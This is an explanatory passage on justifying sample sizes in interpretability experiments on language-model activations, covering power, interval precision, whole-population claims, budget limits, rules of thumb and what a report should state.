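Suppose the researcher in the running example considers shifts below 0.05 negligible and shifts above 0.10 important. To avoid including both kinds of shift, the interval can be at most 0.05 wide. That is a margin of 0.025 on each side, which requires (1.96 × 0.45 / 0.025)², or about 1,245 pairs. The 159 pairs from the power calculation give a margin of 0.07. With an observed difference of 0.08, the interval would then run from 0.01 to 0.15, and the researcher could declare an effect without knowing whether it was negligible or important.

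Lakens's reservation about planning for precision is that there is little guidance on how narrow an interval should be. He agrees with the psychologist Richard Morey that people who want a narrow interval usually want to tell one effect from another, which is a hypothesis test. The backdrop does give a reason for choosing a particular width, but Higgs and Amrhein would interpret the ends of the interval loosely rather than use them as a test.

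Their criticism of assumptions applies partly to their own method, because the width of an interval also depends on the standard deviation, independence and the sampling of prompts. They acknowledge that people can calculate precision as thoughtlessly as power. Still, an interval is more useful than a test when the size of the effect matters, and it doesn't require a guess at the true effect. Power is the more direct guide when the claim is only that some effect exists.

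Higgs and Amrhein also think that researchers who can't say which values would matter should admit that they have no basis for choosing a sample size, and treat the study as exploratory. Researchers measuring projections onto a new direction will often be in this position. Higgs and Amrhein write mainly for animal and clinical researchers, who have an ethical reason not to use more subjects than they need. Prompts don't raise that concern, so an exploratory study of activations can use all the prompts available, as long as nobody later presents it as a planned test.

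### Other reasons for a sample size

Lakens accepts several justifications besides power and precision. One is that the researcher measured the whole population. If a claim concerns only the 500 questions in a particular benchmark, and the model runs deterministically on all of them, there is no sampling error to plan for. A random sample of n from a population of N has a standard error smaller than usual by a factor of

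√((N − n) / (N − 1))

For 200 of the 500 questions this is 0.78. The correction applies only if the claim stops at those 500 questions.

A limited budget is also a legitimate reason for choosing a sample size. A small study can be worthwhile if someone has to make a decision anyway, since a little data is better than none. It can also be worthwhile if others will later combine it with similar studies. Lakens asks researchers who justify a sample this way to report the smallest effect that could reach significance and the expected width of the confidence interval, so that readers know how informative the study can be.

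He is more critical of rules of thumb. When he started his doctorate in 2005, researchers around him commonly used 15 people per condition, and nobody could tell him why. Copying a previous study's sample size is no better unless the original reasons still apply. A rule with a clear purpose can be useful. For example, the psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed making a replication 2.5 times as large as the original. If the true effect is zero, the replication then has an 80% chance of ruling out any effect that the original had at least a 33% chance of detecting. If the original used 20 prompts per set, the replication could rule out effects of about 0.5 or more, but not an effect of 0.1.

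Some researchers have no justification for their sample size. Lakens suggests they say so instead of inventing one afterwards, and then report which effects the study could have detected.

### What a report should state

A reader should be able to reconstruct the plan. For the running example, this short statement would be enough: "We drew 400 questions at random from a public collection and wrote a blunt and a polite version of each. We ran one test, at a layer and along a direction that we had chosen using other prompts. The smallest difference of interest was 0.1, because a difference that large would raise a monitor's false alarms by about a third. The within-pair differences had a standard deviation of 0.47, so the minimum detectable effect was 0.066. The mean difference was 0.080, with a 95% interval from 0.034 to 0.126." A reader can see from this that the effect is probably real,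 but that the study doesn't establish whether it is above or below 0.1.

The report should give the standard deviation, which is the most useful number for anyone planning a similar experiment, and a paired study should also give the correlation within pairs. Lakens asks researchers to list every planned test with its significance level, explain why they chose the effect size, and provide the code for the power calculation. If the researcher looked at the data before the study ended, the report should give the number of looks and the stopping rule. If the examples share prompts, templates or topics, it should give the number of independent units as well as the number of measurements.

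A report of a null result should state the detection limit in the same sentence. Reblitz-Richardson, for example, reports no detectable link between two directions above a cosine similarity of 0.10, instead of calling them unrelated. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting how much the circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, well above the 0.56 they found across their own models and tasks.
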